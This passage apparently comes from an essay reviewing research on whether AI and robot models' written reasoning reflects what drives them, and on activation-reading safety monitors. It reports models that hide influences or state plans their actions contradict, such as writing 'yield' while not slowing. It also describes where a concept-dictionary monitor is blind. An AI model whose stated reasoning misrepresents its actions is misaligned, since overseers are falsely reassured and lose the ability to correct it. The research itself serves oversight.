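*Why Models Know But Don't Say* and Google's training run both show models using the words they later left out. A less direct approach is to ask a model to check its own work afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that solved problems with illogical steps they did not flag. Claude 3.7 Sonnet later labelled a step as clearly illogical in all 13 problems where people had confirmed one. This suggests it could have flagged the errors at the time. But it also found an illogical step in 40 of the other 56 problems, so it may just have been labelling steps as illogical too readily.

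### What VLMs leave out about pictures

When a model doesn't mention something that influenced its answer, it may have left it out or had no access to it, and these are harder to tell apart when the influence is in an image. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that vision-language models rarely mentioned subtle biasing features of an image, but mentioned biases stated in the text more often.

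*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) compared visual and written influence on the same questions. The researchers asked small VLMs about the colour of a polygon and suggested a wrong answer with marks in the image, a written hint, or both. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called an octagon purple when there was no suggestion. With either the marks or the hint, it called the octagon red and did not mention what had prompted the change.

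The main comparison used 50 scenes that this model got right without any suggestion. With marks alone, it gave the suggested wrong answer in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation did not mention the marks. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model gave that answer in 49 scenes, and only 6 of its explanations mentioned neither the hint nor the marks. Most of this apparent gain in honesty came from the 35 explanations that mentioned only the written hint, while 8 mentioned the marks.

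Rahimiakbar and colleagues say that these counts cannot show whether the model failed to perceive the marks or perceived them and did not report them. With marks alone, the model usually chose the marked answer, so information about the marks must have reached the language model, which produces the answer. But that information may have only made the model more likely to answer "red", without enabling it to describe a mark. Asking the model whether the picture contained any marks would help separate these possibilities.

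The researchers also asked the model to describe its evidence and acknowledge any suggestions before it answered. In 40 of the polygon scenes with both suggestions, silent errors fell from 6 to none, so the model had been able to mention at least one of the suggestions. But it still gave the suggested wrong answer in 39 of the 40. With recoloured photographs, the same request raised the share of suggested errors from 83 to 95 per cent, and nearly all of these errors were silent. Overseers therefore cannot rely on such a request to produce a fuller report or a better answer.

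### Does a written plan drive the robot?

A robot's written plan is of little use to an overseer if changing the plan would not change how the robot moves. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether plans affect movement by improving the plans. They trained a separate model to predict, from the camera images and the first part of a plan, whether the whole plan would be correct. When the plan seemed likely to go wrong, their method made better next words more probable, without changing the robot model itself.

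This worked well for Alpamayo 1.5, a model that drives cars. An AI judge rated 90.0 per cent of the model's reasoning correct, up from 75.9 per cent. In the 300 hardest simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. The model wrote more than twice as many statements about braking, and the total loss of speed after such statements almost tripled. The researchers had changed only the text, so the text must have affected the driving.

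DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, also wrote better plans afterwards, but its task completion rate went from 79 to 78 per cent. When it wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved as stated in only 9.0 per cent of cases. It moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent, and by no more than 2 millimetres in the rest. The lack of movement may be misleading, because a robot that intends to grasp a cup may still be reaching for it when the ten-step measurement period ends. Such delays explain the opposite movements less well. After the robot wrote that it would let go, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. In a smaller test of 100 episodes, the robot succeeded 86 times with its own reasoning, 89 times with correct reasoning and 90 times with gibberish.

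Trinh and colleagues studied the same robot model and found that its reasoning could strongly affect its success. They gave it instructions that named the wrong object, then replaced its reasoning with what it would have written if the instruction had been right. This raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points, though the rate was still 38.0 points below normal. This is compatible with Karnik and colleagues' result, because in their tests the robot could get the goal from the instruction and do without the plan, whereas in Trinh and colleagues' test only the plan named the right goal. The plan may therefore guide which object this robot handles without controlling when its fingers close. If so, an overseer could learn from the plan that the robot will pick up the knife, but not how close the blade will come to someone's hand.

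How much a plan matters also depends on whether the model writes it before or after acting. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave false reasoning to models that reason before acting, and the models' score for navigation decisions fell from 72 to 12 per cent. But models that the researchers trained to choose an action first and explain it afterwards performed better, which gives developers a reason to put the explanation after the decision. A later explanation may still be accurate, but it cannot have caused the decision, and correcting it cannot change the decision.

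Training can also strengthen the connection between a model's written reasoning and its actions. According to *ARC* (2026), the part of a robot model that produces movements attended little to the written reasoning and relied mainly on the image. After the developers trained the model on reasoning that spelled out the causes and effects of each movement, that part attended much more to the reasoning. However, attention is only weak evidence that the reasoning influenced the movements.

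### Hazards that change the path but not the words

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether a robot can respond to danger without mentioning it. They used an AI image editor to add hazards, such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists, to 66 driving scenes. An AI judge then assessed separately whether each model's reasoning and its planned path responded appropriately to the hazard.

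The most responsive model was one the researchers had trained to keep its reasoning and actions consistent. Its path responded appropriately in 21 scenes (31.8 per cent), but its reasoning did so in only 12 (18.2 per cent), so in at least 9 scenes the path suited the hazard and the reasoning did not. This would be expected if a state that registered the hazard affected the steering but not the stated reasoning. But some of the paths may have suited the hazard by chance, and the judge may have made mistakes. Researchers could remove only the hazard from those scenes and see whether the path changed back. If it did, they could look for the state responsible.

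The same study found the opposite problem. One model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, but steered without slowing. In both cases, an overseer who read only the text would have been reassured.

Foutter and colleagues point out that even if a plan matches the scene and the movement perfectly, it may not have produced the movement. The model might have produced the movement in some other way and generated a plausible justification.

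### Monitors that read activations

A monitor that reads a robot's activations does not need the robot to say anything. In the invented example, a probe could give the owner the number 0.72 directly, and the stop rule would work. This would avoid the problems of no access and omission. It would also avoid the problem of coarse words, provided that the people who label the training scenes do not reintroduce it. If they sort scenes into "safe", "caution" and "unsafe", the labels contain no information about how 0.69 differs from 0.79. Comparing pairs of scenes would be better, as would using measurements such as the time until the blade would touch the hand.

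Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, built a monitor for VLAs from a dictionary of concepts, in the interpretability sense. One AI model listed things that appear in the robot's training scenes, such as bowls, knives and gasoline. Another wrote sentences about each of them and rated how dangerous it was, from 0 to 1. The researchers fed these sentences to the VLA, recorded the activations in its last layer, and took the main direction along which the activations for each concept varied. While the robot works, the monitor describes its current state as a mixture of a few of these directions and calculates

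harm score = Σ *w* × |*z*|

where *w* is the danger rating of a concept, *z* is how strongly its direction is present, and the sum runs over all the harmful concepts.

For example, suppose knives have a rating of 0.8 and gasoline 0.9. If the knife direction has strength 0.9 and the gasoline direction has strength 0.1, the score is 0.72 + 0.09, or 0.81. If the threshold is 0.7, the monitor intervenes by weakening the most dangerous directions, without stopping the robot. It might reduce the knife direction from 0.9 to 0.45 and leave everything else unchanged.

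Wen and colleagues report that this method reduced the success rate of harmful instructions and attacks by more than 70 per cent, while the robots could still do their ordinary tasks. One harmful instruction was to turn on a stove and put a can of gasoline on it. The result is useful, but the hazard in this example is named in the instruction, so it doesn't show that the monitor would notice a child's hand moving under the knife while the robot was following a harmless instruction to slice a carrot.

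The harm score is graded, so it keeps differences of degree that a report of "caution" loses. But the monitor can detect a danger only through things that have names. The score for a scene is a sum over the things in it, with no term for how close the knife is to the child. Distance could affect the score only by changing how strongly the "knife" or "child" direction is present. If the robot has a nonconceptual state that tracks the danger itself, the method does not ensure that the dictionary will capture it. The state could be in the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves out, which passes through unchanged.

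Weakening a direction could also backfire. If the robot slows down because it registers the knife, a monitor that makes it register the knife less may speed it up. When the danger is in the scene and not in the instruction, stopping the arm would be safer.

A monitor for danger itself would need to read an internal state that represents danger, and nobody has yet isolated such a state in a robot model. The activity that Vo and Phung measured may partly reflect movement. A separate VLM could judge danger instead, but it would have its own blind spots, as the VLM judge in HazardArena did for hazards to property.

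### Can internal states be put into words afterwards?

Another approach is to train a model to translate activations into words. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a language model to answer questions about a language model's activations. This translator could, for instance, uncover hidden instructions governing the model's behaviour. A similar translator could in principle be attached to a robot's vision encoder or action expert, which would solve the problem of access but bring back the problem of coarse words. Asked "Is the child in danger?", it would answer "yes" at both 0.72 and 0.95. It would do better with a question such as "Is this more dangerous than the scene a second ago?", as long as its training had included such comparisons.

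A translator can also describe more than the original model could. Its answers draw on its own training as well as on the activations, so the robot may not have the concept of danger even if the translator calls its state "danger". Rahimiakbar and colleagues took activations from VLMs that had followed a suggestion and inserted them into a separate prompt. The suggestion affected the answer there too, whether or not the original explanation had mentioned it, but they do not conclude that the models were aware of the suggestion.

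In introspection tests, researchers ask a model about its own states without using a translator. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added directions for particular concepts to Claude models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It did better than the models that failed to report an added direction for pain, but was far too unreliable for a safety system. Newer models may do better or worse.

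These directions also came from words, so the tests measure access to states that already match the model's vocabulary. To test a graded state, researchers could add the same direction at two strengths and ask the model which was stronger. They could bring the strengths closer together until the model could no longer tell them apart, and compare that limit with the smallest difference that affects its behaviour. If the arm responded to differences of 0.02 but the model could report only differences of 0.3 or more, its reports would miss most of the differences that guide the arm.

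### New words for what a machine registers

If existing words are too coarse, people could invent new ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vector for that word. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

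*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), a follow-up paper by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, includes a direct test of what is lost when a model explains a new word in ordinary language. The researchers replaced the word with the model's explanation and checked whether the model behaved in the same way. Researchers could do the same with a new word for the kitchen robot's state. If "move as if *blick*" slowed the arm by the right amount at every distance, but the robot's explanation of *blick* only made it slow down in general, the explanation would have left out how much to slow down at each distance.

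Even so, a new word usually adds a new category. A word for risks between 0.7 and 0.8 would let the owner apply the stop rule, but not a rule with a threshold of 0.75. Each new threshold could require another word.

Examples may convey more than words can. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They found directions in its activations that did not correspond to anything in human games, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters studied these positions along with AlphaZero's moves, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind, without anyone first putting the ideas into words. But the study had only four players, all of them exceptional, and good chess moves are fairly easy to verify.

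A robot could also report risk by example. Suppose it stored 101 reference scenes whose encoded risk ran from 0.00 to 1.00. It could then report that the present scene was about as dangerous as scene 72, which would be a way of saying *that dangerous*, like McDowell's *that shade*. The report would be precise enough for any threshold the owner was likely to choose. But the robot would need access to its own state to pick the right scene. Without that access, someone would have to compare the activations for it.

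### Testing behaviour instead

A sceptic can reply that overseers do not need to know any of this. People also act on perceptions they cannot describe. When workers sort chicks by sex, their employers can check the work by counting mistakes. A driving examiner does not ask a learner to explain how she knew when to brake. If the kitchen robot reliably stops before the knife reaches a rubber hand, it might not matter whether the robot has a concept of danger or can write a sentence about it.

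This is a strong reply, and tests of behaviour are necessary anyway, since a robot that describes a hazard perfectly may still keep moving. Overseers can also check behaviour before it happens. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a robot model propose several sequences of movements for each step of its plan, simulates the results, and uses a VLM to choose the sequence that best achieves the step. This improved performance by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods. But the VLM compares the result only with the written plan. If the plan is to put the soup in the basket, a movement that does so while passing a blade over someone's hand could still score highly. To catch this, the check would have to include harms that the plan does not mention.

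Tests also cover only the situations someone thought to try. A robot that slows down for shiny metal would pass every test with steel knives and then fail to slow down for a ceramic one. We trust human drivers in conditions the examiner never tested partly because they see roughly what we see and can be hurt by the same things. We have much less reason to expect either of a robot, whose internal features may not match any human category.

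Behaviour and activations can be more useful together than alone. Suppose engineers recorded a probe's reading of a robot's activations during thousands of trials with rubber hands, steel and ceramic knives, and hot pans. If the reading passed 0.7 shortly before nearly every contact, and rarely at other times, they would have good grounds for a rule that stops the robot at that threshold, even if neither they nor the robot could say what the state represents.
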